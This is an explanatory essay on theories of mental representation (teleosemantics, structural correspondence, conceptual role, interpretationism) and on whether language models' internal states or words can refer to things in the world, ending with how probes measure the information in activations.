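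A machine that did not evolve could still satisfy a teleosemantic theory if learning or a similar process preserved its states because of what they did. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models meets this requirement. Millikan's version also requires an identifiable consumer, and Shea doubts that brains have such consumers because their circuits are full of feedback and cross-connections.

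### Swampman

If content depends on history, something with no history has no content. Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and talks like Davidson, and his friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so teleosemantic theories imply that he has no thoughts about the house or anything else. Davidson also held that content depends on history, but for reasons unrelated to biological functions.

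Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey of philosophers who favour naturalistic theories, in which this example was the main reason for not adopting teleosemantics. Rosa Cao adds that theories based on history also fit poorly with cognitive science, where researchers usually explain behaviour by what is in the brain now.

Dretske replied with another example. Suppose a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, identical except that the needle on the fuel gauge does not move with the level of fuel. The gauge is not broken, even if we are inclined to say it is, because nobody designed it to do anything. Dretske thinks our intuitions about Swampman mislead us in the same way. His reply is less convincing if Swampman is conscious. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is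 red, and that sounds like a state with content.

Shea answers that Swampman's states have no content at first but soon acquire some. On his view, we attribute content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and when Swampman first appears, nothing he does counts as a success or a failure. Shea imagines two monkeys created by lightning. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first, neither is getting anything right or wrong. But the first monkey gets grapes, which reinforces its way of reaching and helps to keep it alive, while the second gets nothing. Once this has gone on for a while, the first monkey's reaching has a function, and the monkey can represent where a grape is and be wrong about it.

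This is easier to accept than the view that Swampman would have no thoughts even after a long life of learning. It also suggests that a newly built machine might have no content of its own until it gets feedback from its surroundings. A copy of a trained network differs from Swampman because it resembles the original as a result of copying. The original's training therefore helps to explain why the copy has its states.

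### Structural correspondence

A map represents a region partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between the places. More generally, there is a structural correspondence between a set of internal states and a set of things if we can pair each state *a* with a thing *f(a)* so that a relation R′ holds between two states exactly when some other relation S holds between the things paired with them:

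R′(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b))

Such correspondences are easy to find. We can pair any seven objects in a drawer with any seven towns, however we like, and call two objects "linked" if their towns are neighbours. The objects then correspond perfectly to the towns, but they are not a map of them.

To rule out such cases, Shea requires the system to exploit the correspondence. His main example, as Egan describes it, is the rat's hippocampus, where *place cells* fire when the rat is in particular locations. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, and the rat uses this pattern to work out routes. By contrast, nothing in the drawer depends on which objects are "linked".

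Accidental matches are also a practical problem when researchers compare neural networks. Landau and Keren describe a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious correlations. When they corrected for this, many of the similarities others had reported between different models' encodings disappeared.

Even a correspondence that a system exploits may not determine what the system represents. If Judy and Trudy are identical twins, a photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Structure does not settle what the frog represents either. Neighbouring cells in the frog's array correspond to neighbouring places, but each cell triggers its own movement of the tongue, and nothing in Shea's simplified frog uses the relations between cells. Even if something did, those relations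 would show where the target was, not whether it was a fly or a bee.

So a machine would need states whose relations match relations in the world, and a process that uses those relations. It would probably also need a causal connection to the particular things it represents.

### Conceptual role

Some philosophers hold that a state gets its content from its relations to other states. Someone has the concept *and* if they infer "A and B" from "A" together with "B", and infer both "A" and "B" from "A and B". Similarly, the concept *dog* might get its content from inferences such as those from "it is brown and furry and barks" to "it is a dog", and from "it is a dog" to "it might bite".

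If a concept's content depends on every inference it is used in, learning a single fact changes the content of all one's concepts. Two people with different beliefs about dogs would never mean quite the same thing by "dog". Counting only the inferences essential to each concept would avoid this, but according to Shea, nobody has found a set that most users of a concept share and that also distinguishes it from other concepts. He thinks the theory that inferences determine content has had little success, except perhaps for logical words like "and".

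As the adding device showed, relations between internal states also do not determine what the states are about. In the frog, R does little except trigger the tongue, and it does so in the same way whether the target is a fly or a bee. A computer can easily have states with rich inferential roles, but something else would have to connect them to flies, cups or dogs.

### Interpretationism

Davidson and Daniel Dennett start from the behaviour of a whole agent. For Davidson, a key part of having beliefs and desires is being interpretable as a roughly rational agent whose choices fit a set of probabilities and preferences. In decision theory, such an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of Σₛ P(s)U(a, s), where P(s) is the probability it gives to the world being in state *s*, and U(a, s) is how much it values the result of doing *a* in that state.

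Dennett calls predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires "taking the intentional stance". If a colleague agrees to meet Shea at a café in Canberra in three months, Shea can predict where she will be that morning. Nobody could predict this in practice by calculating the movements of the particles in her body. Dennett argues that such patterns in behaviour are real whether or not anyone notices them, so observers do not decide which systems have beliefs.

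The theory's main limitation here is that it attributes content to agents rather than to states inside them. Neither Davidson nor Dennett offered it as a theory of what a particular group of neurons represents. It also does little to settle what the frog represents. "It thinks there is a fly" and "it thinks there is food" predict the same snaps, but they differ on whether the frog is wrong when it snaps at a pellet. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which is correct, and he does not consider that a problem.

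On this approach, a machine's behaviour must be rich and stable enough for us to predict it well by attributing beliefs and desires to the machine. Its internal workings matter only insofar as they affect that behaviour.

### A robot vacuum's map

Suppose a robot vacuum explores a flat with a distance sensor and stores a grid in its memory. The robot's makers would say that each square stands for a patch of floor. The robot marks each square "clear" or "blocked" and uses the grid to plan its way back to its charging dock. One square is marked "blocked" because a chair was there, but someone has since taken the chair away. The robot now detours around empty floor, and most people would say that its map is wrong.

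If content is just information, this is hard to say. On Dretske's strict definition, the mark no longer carries the information that something is in the way. On the weaker definition, the mark still makes it more probable that there is an obstacle, but it also makes it more probable that there was one before, which is true.

Fodor's theory probably implies that the mark is about the sensor. Obstacles cause marks only by causing sensor readings, and glare from a window might cause the same reading even if obstacles did not. If so, the mark is correct, because the reading occurred.

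*Teleosemantic theories* can count the mark as an error only if the map has a function. Shea's definition allows functions that come from design. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories notes that a function cannot explain original content if it depends on someone's intentions. If the map's function comes only from design, the map's content is derived, like that of Dennett's vending machine.

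Shea describes a simple robot that could do better. One of its internal states, *r*, varies with its position along a line, and another, *t*, sets its destination. The difference δ = t − r controls the wheels, so the robot moves until δ is zero. In one version, *t* changes at random until the robot happens to stop at a power source and recharge, and then stays fixed. Reaching the power source has then become one of the robot's functions through learning, although nobody chose that destination. If interference makes the robot stop elsewhere, we can explain the failure by saying that *r* misrepresents its position. A vacuum could acquire functions in the same way if it kept the ways of mapping that got it back to its dock and changed the rest.

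*Structural correspondence* suits the map well, because the robot uses the distances between squares to plan its route. But the flat upstairs may have exactly the same layout and still have a chair in that spot. If the map were about that flat, the mark would be correct. The map is about the flat downstairs, presumably because the robot made it there.

*Conceptual role* gives the mark a much thinner content. "Blocked" makes the route planner avoid a square, but it would do the same if the robot were running in a simulation with no floor. A theorist could include the sensors and wheels in the mark's role, but the theory would then be close to the causal and functional ones.

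*Interpretationism* lets us say that the robot wants to reach its dock and falsely believes that something is in the way. This description predicts the detour. But on Davidson's version, it is doubtful that the robot has beliefs, because it makes so few choices that there is little to interpret.

| Theory | What the "blocked" mark represents | Is it wrong once the chair has gone? | What the verdict turns on |
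|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Whatever the mark makes certain, or more probable | No | Whether content is anything more than information |
| Asymmetric dependence | Probably a sensor reading | No | Which causes of the mark depend on which others |
| Function fixed by selection | An obstacle on that patch of floor | Yes, if the map has a function | Whether the function comes from learning or only from design |
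| Structural correspondence | An obstacle at a certain point in a layout | Yes, if the map is about this flat | Whether the robot uses the layout, and what ties the map to this flat |
| Conceptual role | Something to avoid | Not on the basis of internal role alone | Whether the role includes the sensors and wheels |
| Interpretationism | Nothing by itself; the robot believes its way is blocked | Yes, the robot's belief is false | Whether attributing beliefs is the best way to predict the robot |

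### Where theorists agree and disagree

As noted earlier, many theorists require both information and use, and some accept a match in structure in place of information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature. Yetman measures this by how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result must be greater than zero.
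- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. But someone using the map to find their way does nothing related to ink, so by these conditions the map does not represent ink for them. If they use the map only to soak up spilled milk, they are not using its information about the streets either. The robot vacuum's map appears to meet all four conditions for representing the layout of the flat.

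Researchers do not fully agree. Baker and colleagues distinguish information that a system uses from information that is merely in a format it could use, and some researchers require only the latter. Baker and colleagues doubt that any single definition would satisfy even all of their co-authors.

Theorists also disagree about whether use has to involve success. Shea holds that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman objects that a traveller who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but is still using a map. The example is not decisive, because a printed map gets its content from the people who made it. A state inside an animal or a network has no mapmaker to give it content, and if it had only ever led to failure, it would be hard to say what it was supposed to represent.

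The choice of theory depends partly on what one wants to explain. Interpretationism may be a good account of what a whole agent believes, but a researcher who wants to know what a particular pattern of activations represents needs a theory that applies to individual states. The theory must also allow those states to be wrong, which a theory based on information alone does not. A theory like Shea's, which combines information or structure with function, meets both needs better than the others. Its drawback is that what a state represents depends on the system's history as well as how it works now.

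No theory yet gives states content as precise as the content people ordinarily attribute to thoughts. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan writes that neither informational nor teleosemantic theories can do so. Concepts like *democracy*, *quark* and *tomorrow* are especially difficult. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, are not caused by tomorrow, because it hasn't happened yet.

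Egan argues, more radically, that we can explain how the frog feeds without saying that R represents a fly. We need only describe the frog's cells, the things they correlate with and the history that preserved the mechanism. In her view, saying that R represents a fly is a convenient summary of some of those facts. Shea replies that anyone who accepts those facts, and agrees that they explain why the frog succeeds or fails, has already accepted everything he means by representation.

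## Whether a system trained on text can represent the things the text is about

Most theories of content require some connection between a state and the thing it represents. A frog's eye receives light from flies, and a robot vacuum's sensor measures the distance to a chair. A language model trained only on text has never received light from a cup, so it is unclear how any of its activations could be about one. Researchers use the term *grounding* for whatever connects a state or a word to the thing it is about.

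### The dictionary, the octopus and the apple machine

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the *symbol grounding problem* with the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner might memorise the whole dictionary without discovering that one of the words stands for horses. Harnad thought that a program that manipulates symbols by rules was in the same position, and that its symbols had meaning only for the people who read them.

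Searle had asked whether such a program understands anything, but Harnad asked only how its symbols could have meaning, and he thought this problem could be solved. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad wanted to connect the symbols to internal records of how objects look and to detectors for the features that members of a category share. He expected neural networks to provide both.

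Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. In their story (retold in Williams 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*), two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its answers seem sensible, but when it sends the signal for "coconut", it cannot connect that signal to coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

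They also thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop this part of the story, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The argument doesn't need it, since the point, as with the Chinese room, is that even perfect answers might not be about coconuts.

Hilary Putnam imagined a comparable machine in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). It talks about apples well enough to pass for a person, but it has no sense organs and could not recognise an apple. Putnam considered the reply that the machine has a causal connection with apples, since its programmers have seen them. He thought this connection was too weak, because the machine would go on talking about apples in the same way if there were no apples left.

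The octopus has a connection of this kind too. An islander sees a coconut and sends a message about it, and the message reaches the octopus. So these examples do not show that a text-only system lacks a causal connection with the world, and they leave open whether an indirect connection is enough for representation.

### Five kinds of grounding

A language model computes with vectors, and these are less arbitrary than the symbols in Harnad's example. Training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. But those similarities also come from text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's problem returns as the *vector grounding problem*: how could a model's vectors be about anything outside language? They find that researchers use "grounding" for at least five things:

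- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it represents, as the word "Paris" is connected to the city.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a concept to representations of perception and movement, such as the concept of football to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking.
- *Relational grounding* connects words to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- *Communicative grounding* is the work speakers do in a conversation to make sure they understand each other.
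- *Epistemic grounding* connects expressions to a store of knowledge, such as the medical rules that MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing infections, looked up.

They argue that only referential grounding would solve the problem. Relational grounding leaves the learner with words defined only by other words. Database entries need a meaning just as much as the words linked to them. Two people who check that they mean the same thing by "dog" must already mean something by it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the problem is still unsolved but agrees that reference is the relevant notion.

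Harnad's own answer, sensorimotor grounding, is harder to dismiss. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it connects one representation to another inside the same system without explaining how the sensory representation comes to be about anything. One could say that the sensory representation resembles what it represents, but then the resemblance, rather than the sensorimotor connection, would explain what it is about.

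Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime. A model trained to predict the next moment in such recordings would link the word "football" to the look of the ball and the feel of kicking it. Yet it would have learned from other people's recordings and never from a football, much as a language model learns from other people's sentences. They accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but consider this a difference of degree.

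### How text connects a model to things

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding, both taken from teleosemantic theories. A state must carry information about something in the world through an appropriate causal connection, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, the causal chain runs through people. Someone sees a red cup and writes about it, the sentence becomes part of the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to predict sentences like it. General patterns in language also reflect the world. For example, people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

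People rely on such chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in the same chain. They deny that this makes the model's content merely borrowed. A child who learns about uranium from a teacher has thoughts about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them.

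The comparison with people has a weakness. Someone who reads about uranium already knows words such as "metal" and "heavy", and learned some of them by seeing and touching things, whereas a language model trained only on text learned none of its words that way. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on people's contact with the world.

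Harnad's dictionary example gives us a reason to doubt that a text-only system could *know* what its words mean, and a weaker reason to doubt that any of its states represent things. His learner wants to find out what the Chinese words mean, and cannot do so from a dictionary alone. But on theories like Millikan's and Shea's, a system's states need only the right connections and the right history to represent things, and the system does not have to find out what they represent. Ana's visual system, for example, represented edges long before she knew anything about vision.

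Putnam's objection that the machine would not notice if apples vanished is also less decisive than it seems. If all the enriched uranium in the world vanished tonight, most people would keep talking about it as they do now until they heard the news. A model's weights would stay the same until developers trained it again, but a model that can search the web could learn the news much as most people would.

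Williams raises a different difficulty, which is that a word is often a poor sign that the thing it refers to is present, because people talk about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional. This makes it hard for a model to have states that carry information about a particular coconut. It can more easily have states that carry information about coconuts in general, because even made-up stories about coconuts usually have them growing on palm trees.

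### What training selects for

The second condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, the correct token is whichever one came next in the text, whether or not the text is true. When a model processes an essay claiming that the earth is flat, it does best by predicting more such claims. A state that tracked the writer's opinions would help with this, but one that tracked the shape of the earth might not. This supports Butlin's doubt about whether next-token prediction can give states functions that concern the outside world.

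Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that posttraining can supply such functions. The prompts include factual questions with one true answer, and human raters rank the model's answers partly by truthfulness. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Suppose a pattern of activations carries information about which country a city is in. If raters prefer answers that put Canberra in Australia, training will tend to preserve the pattern because it helps the model give true answers. Carrying that information then becomes the pattern's function. If the pattern later leads the model to put Canberra in New Zealand, the pattern has misrepresented where Canberra is.

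A model that frequently makes up facts can still have states that represent things in the world. Prey animals often react to harmless noises as if a predator were near, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed attack, yet their states can still represent predators.

The main weakness of the argument is that raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training will favour states that fit the mistake, so perhaps the function of the states is to track what raters will approve of. The same problem arose with the frog, which got its food by snapping at anything small, dark and moving. But if the raters look up where Canberra is, the fact that it is in Australia helps explain why they approved of the answer. That fact does not explain their approval if they rewarded the answer because it sounded confident or flattered them. The argument is therefore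 most convincing for subjects on which raters checked the answers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves restrict it to areas where the training emphasised factual accuracy.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also adjust simple automatic controllers until they work well, and asks what the difference is. There may be no difference in kind, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that having content makes a system intelligent.

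They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining may sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways. A model could memorise sequences of words, or it could track the situation the text describes and use that to predict many different wordings. The second method needs far fewer parameters, so training should favour it. The Othello model described earlier seems to be an example.

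Othello is an unusually favourable case, though, because anyone who knows the rules can work out where every piece is from a list of moves. The sentence "The cup is red", by contrast, does not determine the colour of any cup. A model that tracked the situation a text describes would do so equally well if the description were false. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining gives a model's internal states functions concerning the world only in limited areas, where the text provides the right kind of feedback.

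They mention one more possible source of such functions. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, such as matching colour names to numerical codes for their mixtures of red, green and blue. The right answer depends on the colour as well as on how people use its name. The model's states might therefore acquire a function that lasts only as long as the prompt. This stretches the idea of a history of selection, because the model's weights do not change.

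### Whether a camera or a body would help

On this account, a language model could represent cups without a camera or a body, provided that its training selected states because they carried information about cups. Adding a camera or a body would not be enough by itself.

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training only teaches it which images and captions go together. This may be too strict, because people usually write captions by looking at the picture, so whether a match is correct often depends on what was in front of the camera. If human raters' judgements can connect a chatbot's training to the world, it is not obvious why caption writers' judgements could not do the same for CLIP.

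In SayCan, a clearer example, a language model breaks a spoken or written instruction into simple actions, which a robot then carries out. The model is not trained further on whether the robot succeeds, so its states have the same history as before, and connecting it to a robot does not change what they represent. Searle gave a similar answer to the robot reply, but he thought that connecting a program to a robot could never make a difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it could if success and failure shaped the system's states.

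Some newer robots do learn this way. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images, language, and the robot's body position and movements. Training preserves some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings as intended. The case that a state represents a cup is more direct if the state helps a gripper close around the cup than if it helps a chatbot answer questions about cups.

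The post also warns that even if the internal states of such systems represent something, what they represent may not match human concepts. A model might track features of the world that help with prediction or control but that people have no word for.

### Whether matching structure is enough

The octopus argument is most persuasive if only causal connections can give a state its content. Some philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by appealing to structure. The similarities between a model's activations for different colour words, for example, partly match the similarities between the colours. Similar correspondences exist for places and dates. Perhaps the activations represent colours as a map represents a town, by sharing their structure.

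Williams argues that such a correspondence is not enough to show that the model represents colours, because there are two other possible explanations. It could be a coincidence, since structural correspondences are easy to find. Or the activations could correspond to something else that has the same structure as the colours, most obviously language. People use "red" and "orange" in more similar contexts than "red" and "green", so a model that tracked only the use of words would still develop activations that resemble the arrangement of colours.

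To rule out these explanations, we would have to show that the model uses the correspondence, and that its success at some task depends on how well its activations match the colours themselves. But a text-only model seems to perform only tasks that involve text. If a rat uses its internal map badly, it fails to reach the food, whereas the immediate result of an error in a model's internal arrangement of colours is that it produces different words. Williams still considers it a serious possibility that language models represent things in the world. However, appealing to structure does not avoid Butlin's doubt, because we still have to decide whether the model's task is to produce likely text or to say something true about colours.

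Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to the idea that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. We cannot look inside other people's minds to check that the word "Paris" is attached to the city, so we judge whether they are talking about Paris by their ability to distinguish it from other places, accept corrections, answer questions and carry on a conversation about it. Rhee calls the structured set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and social practices behind these abilities a *referential profile*.

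Rhee argues that people's profiles of things leave traces in their writing, and that training converts those traces into numerical relations among a model's weights and activations. A profile of the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, would connect it to a city, an appearance and a history. Many profiles share the same set of numbers, and the surrounding text determines which one becomes active, so a model can treat Paris in France differently from Paris in Texas. Rhee thinks that whatever reference models have comes from human practice, and that they do not refer to things as people do.

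The proposal describes in more detail what might happen between the training text and a model's output, but it does less to answer the octopus argument. The abilities Rhee lists are good evidence that a person is referring to Paris, but they may not be what referring to Paris consists of. The octopus could also answer questions and accept corrections about coconuts. On Rhee's own account, the octopus's profile is connected to coconuts because it came from people who had dealings with them, so the indirect causal chain is still essential.

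### Meaning from a concept's role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that critics of language models attach too much importance to reference. Their examples, as Millière and Buckner report them, are "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful even though neither has a clear referent in the world. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, such concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. People use those relations when they write, so a model can learn them from text without contact with the things the text is about.

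If conceptual roles determine meaning, a model's internal states have content because they have the right relations to one another, and its words get their meaning from those states. Experiments that showed how these states interact would then be direct evidence of what the states mean.

The general problems for conceptual role theories apply here too. Millière and Buckner add that statistical links between words may not amount to inferences. "Salt" often appears with "pepper", but nothing about pepper follows from a statement about salt. They also note that Ned Block's version of the theory, one of the best known, includes a concept's connections to perception and action in its role, and a text-only model has no such connections in any straightforward sense.

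The difficulty that Egan's adding device illustrated applies even to logical words. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, gives the example of an AND-gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the circuit computes "and". But 1 could stand for "bright" or "high voltage", and then the circuit would have nothing to do with statements. The problem remains even if we know the values stand for truth and falsehood. If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or".

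Piantadosi and Hill are probably right that some concepts depend heavily on their relations to others. Concepts such as *justice* suit their argument because there is no object to point to. But cups and coconuts are objects, so a theory of conceptual role would have to explain why a model's states are about coconuts and not about something else whose name plays the same part in the text.

### Whether words can inherit their reference

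Another group of philosophers starts from the words a model produces. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because of a chain of use that goes back to when the person was named. Later speakers need not know much about the person. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's use of "Peano" could refer to him in the same way, because the model acquired the name from text where people had used it to refer to him.

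If they are right, the octopus argument leaves out the history of the signals. The dots and dashes that the octopus received encoded words that people had already used to talk about coconuts.

Kripke added a requirement that may exclude language models. Someone who picks up a name must intend to use it to refer to the same person as the speaker they heard it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be minimal, such as intending to take part in a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models cannot have it.

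Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that speakers need more specific intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, even though the others could easily interpret it as true. So her intention helps determine what she said. Many other words depend on intentions in this way. "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker means tall for a five-year-old.

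The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind need not be conscious or deliberate. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of sports equipment, and the concept that causes her to say "bat" determines what she means. They deny that a language model has anything similar. They argue that it has the same vector for both meanings of "bat", that it breaks words into often meaningless fragments, and that it learns only which tokens tend to occur together.

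The claim about vectors is true only of a model's first step. Every later layer revises a token's vector using the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves comes to differ from the one in a sentence about cricket. Later layers can also combine information from the fragments of a word. If the difference between the two "bat" vectors affects what the model goes on to write, the model has something like Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that neither vector is about bats. But they describe implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and whose properties correlate with the properties of those things, and researchers can look for such units in a model's activations.

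The argument that a model's words are meaningless therefore depends partly on a claim about its internal states. If the model's activations did represent bats and guide its use of the word "bat", the argument would lose much of its support.

Other philosophers try to do without intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several proposals:

- Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention Kripke required. Engineers build models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use, and this preserves the connection between a name and its bearer.
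- Jessica Pepp argues that passing on reference never required an intention. People sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and young children use names competently, so mechanical repetition may be enough.
- Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies such as libraries and printing presses. On this view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, a model's output has meaning because it derives from meaningful text that people wrote.

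Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing, but only because the photocopier reproduces the text faithfully. They doubt that a language model preserves meaning in a comparable way. If a language had the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with completely different meanings, a model trained on its texts would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English and would produce the same output. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns and not to meaning.

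The example shows that a model's weights do not determine what its words mean, but someone who thinks that words inherit their reference already accepts this. They can say that the two models' words mean different things because the models learned from different communities, just as the vending machine's state meant one thing in the United States and another in Panama.

None of these views about borrowed reference gives much reason to attribute content to a model's internal states. If mechanical repetition is enough for "Peano" to refer to Peano, the name refers to him whatever happens inside the model. Someone who rejects the idea of borrowed reference could still accept Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which concerns the history and use of internal states and does not require the model to intend anything.

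### Names for new things

Language models can apparently introduce new names, which a photocopier cannot do. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a model that draws a picture with typed characters and then invents names for the picture's parts. No one has used those names for those parts before, so the model has no earlier reference to inherit. They call this the *novel reference problem*.

Their solution is to add an interpretationist account of a model's attitudes. On this account, a model has beliefs and intentions, including the intention to use a new name for a particular part of the picture, if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. This makes reference depend on attitudes again. Like any interpretationist account, theirs attributes the intention to the whole model rather than to a pattern of activations.

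Pepp makes a less demanding proposal, suggesting that a model might have *basic reference*, the ability to have a particular object in mind, which does not require language, beliefs or intentions. A model might do this by processing its input and what it has already written. Of all these accounts of a model's words, Pepp's has the most direct consequence for its internal states, since some state would have to pick out the part of the picture before the model named it. The object is also unusually easy for a text-only model to access, because the picture consists of characters that the model produced and then received as input, so no one else needs to have seen it first.

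## Testing whether a state carries information and whether the system uses it

If Pepp is right, some state inside a model picks out part of a picture before the model names it. Researchers can look for such states because they can record every activation in a network and change any of them to see what happens. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three familiar conditions on representation into tests: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

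Yetman considers Harding's information criterion nearly identical to his own, and her use criterion close to his conditions about behaviour. Researchers mostly test for information with probes and for use with interventions, which are deliberate changes to activations. Harding takes the system's task as given, so her tests do not show whether that task concerns the world or only text. A model could use information about whether a noun is plural even if none of its states are about anything outside language.

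### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect sentences and label each noun as singular or plural.
2. Run the model on the sentences and record its vector for each noun at a chosen layer.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from the vector. The probe gives each label a probability, and training reduces the same −log p penalty as in pretraining. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
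4. Score the probe on sentences that it did not see during training.

The simplest probes are *linear*. They multiply each number in the vector by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability. Nonlinear probes have at least one extra layer of artificial neurons, so they can find more complicated patterns.

The fourth step guards against a probe that has only memorised its examples. Harding connects this step to Shea's view that a system can exploit a correlation only if the correlation holds for a single underlying reason and not by coincidence. The probe's success on new sentences is evidence of such a reason.

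Harding also accepts part of the argument that a bit string means nothing until someone decodes it. On her account, a single activation vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding it, such as a probe. A successful probe shows that at least one decoding works, but the later layers of the network may decode the vector differently or not use the information at all.

### How many bits a probe reveals

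Harding uses the same measure of information as Yetman, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where Z is now the property, h the activations and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once we know them. Computing this directly is impractical when the vector contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe gives a bound instead, because its expected penalty L on new examples cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty:

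I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L

Suppose that half the nouns are singular and half are plural, so that H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe guesses correctly 90% of the time, and is equally accurate for singular and plural nouns. Once we know its guess, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The guess therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the noun's number. The activations must carry at least that much, since the probe computes its guess from them. They may carry more, which a better probe might recover.

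The penalty also depends on how confident the probe is. If it always gives its guess a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its average penalty is 0.47 bits, and the bound is again 0.53. If it gives every guess a probability of 0.99 but is right equally often, the penalty rises to 0.68 bits and the bound falls to 0.32. The activations are the same in both cases, so a weak bound may be due to an overconfident probe.

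### What the network has added

A probe on a later layer can tell singular from plural nouns with 90% accuracy even if the network has added little information, because most English nouns show their number in their spelling. A probe could learn that "keys" is plural from the vector that enters the first layer, before the model has taken any context into account. So researchers also train a probe on the input layer. If it reaches 88%, it reveals about 0.47 bits, and the later probe reveals only 0.06 bits more. The network has then added little that the probe can read, perhaps the number of a few nouns like "sheep", which have the same singular and plural form.

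Comparing the two scores can also underestimate the network's contribution. A later layer may lose some information about the word while gaining information from the rest of the sentence, so its total score hardly changes. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure only what a layer adds to the baseline. One can do this by giving a probe both vectors. If that probe reached 97%, it would reveal 0.81 bits, and the later layer would have added a good deal of information that the input vector lacked. With their method, Hewitt and colleagues found that properties such as part of speech are accessible at deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

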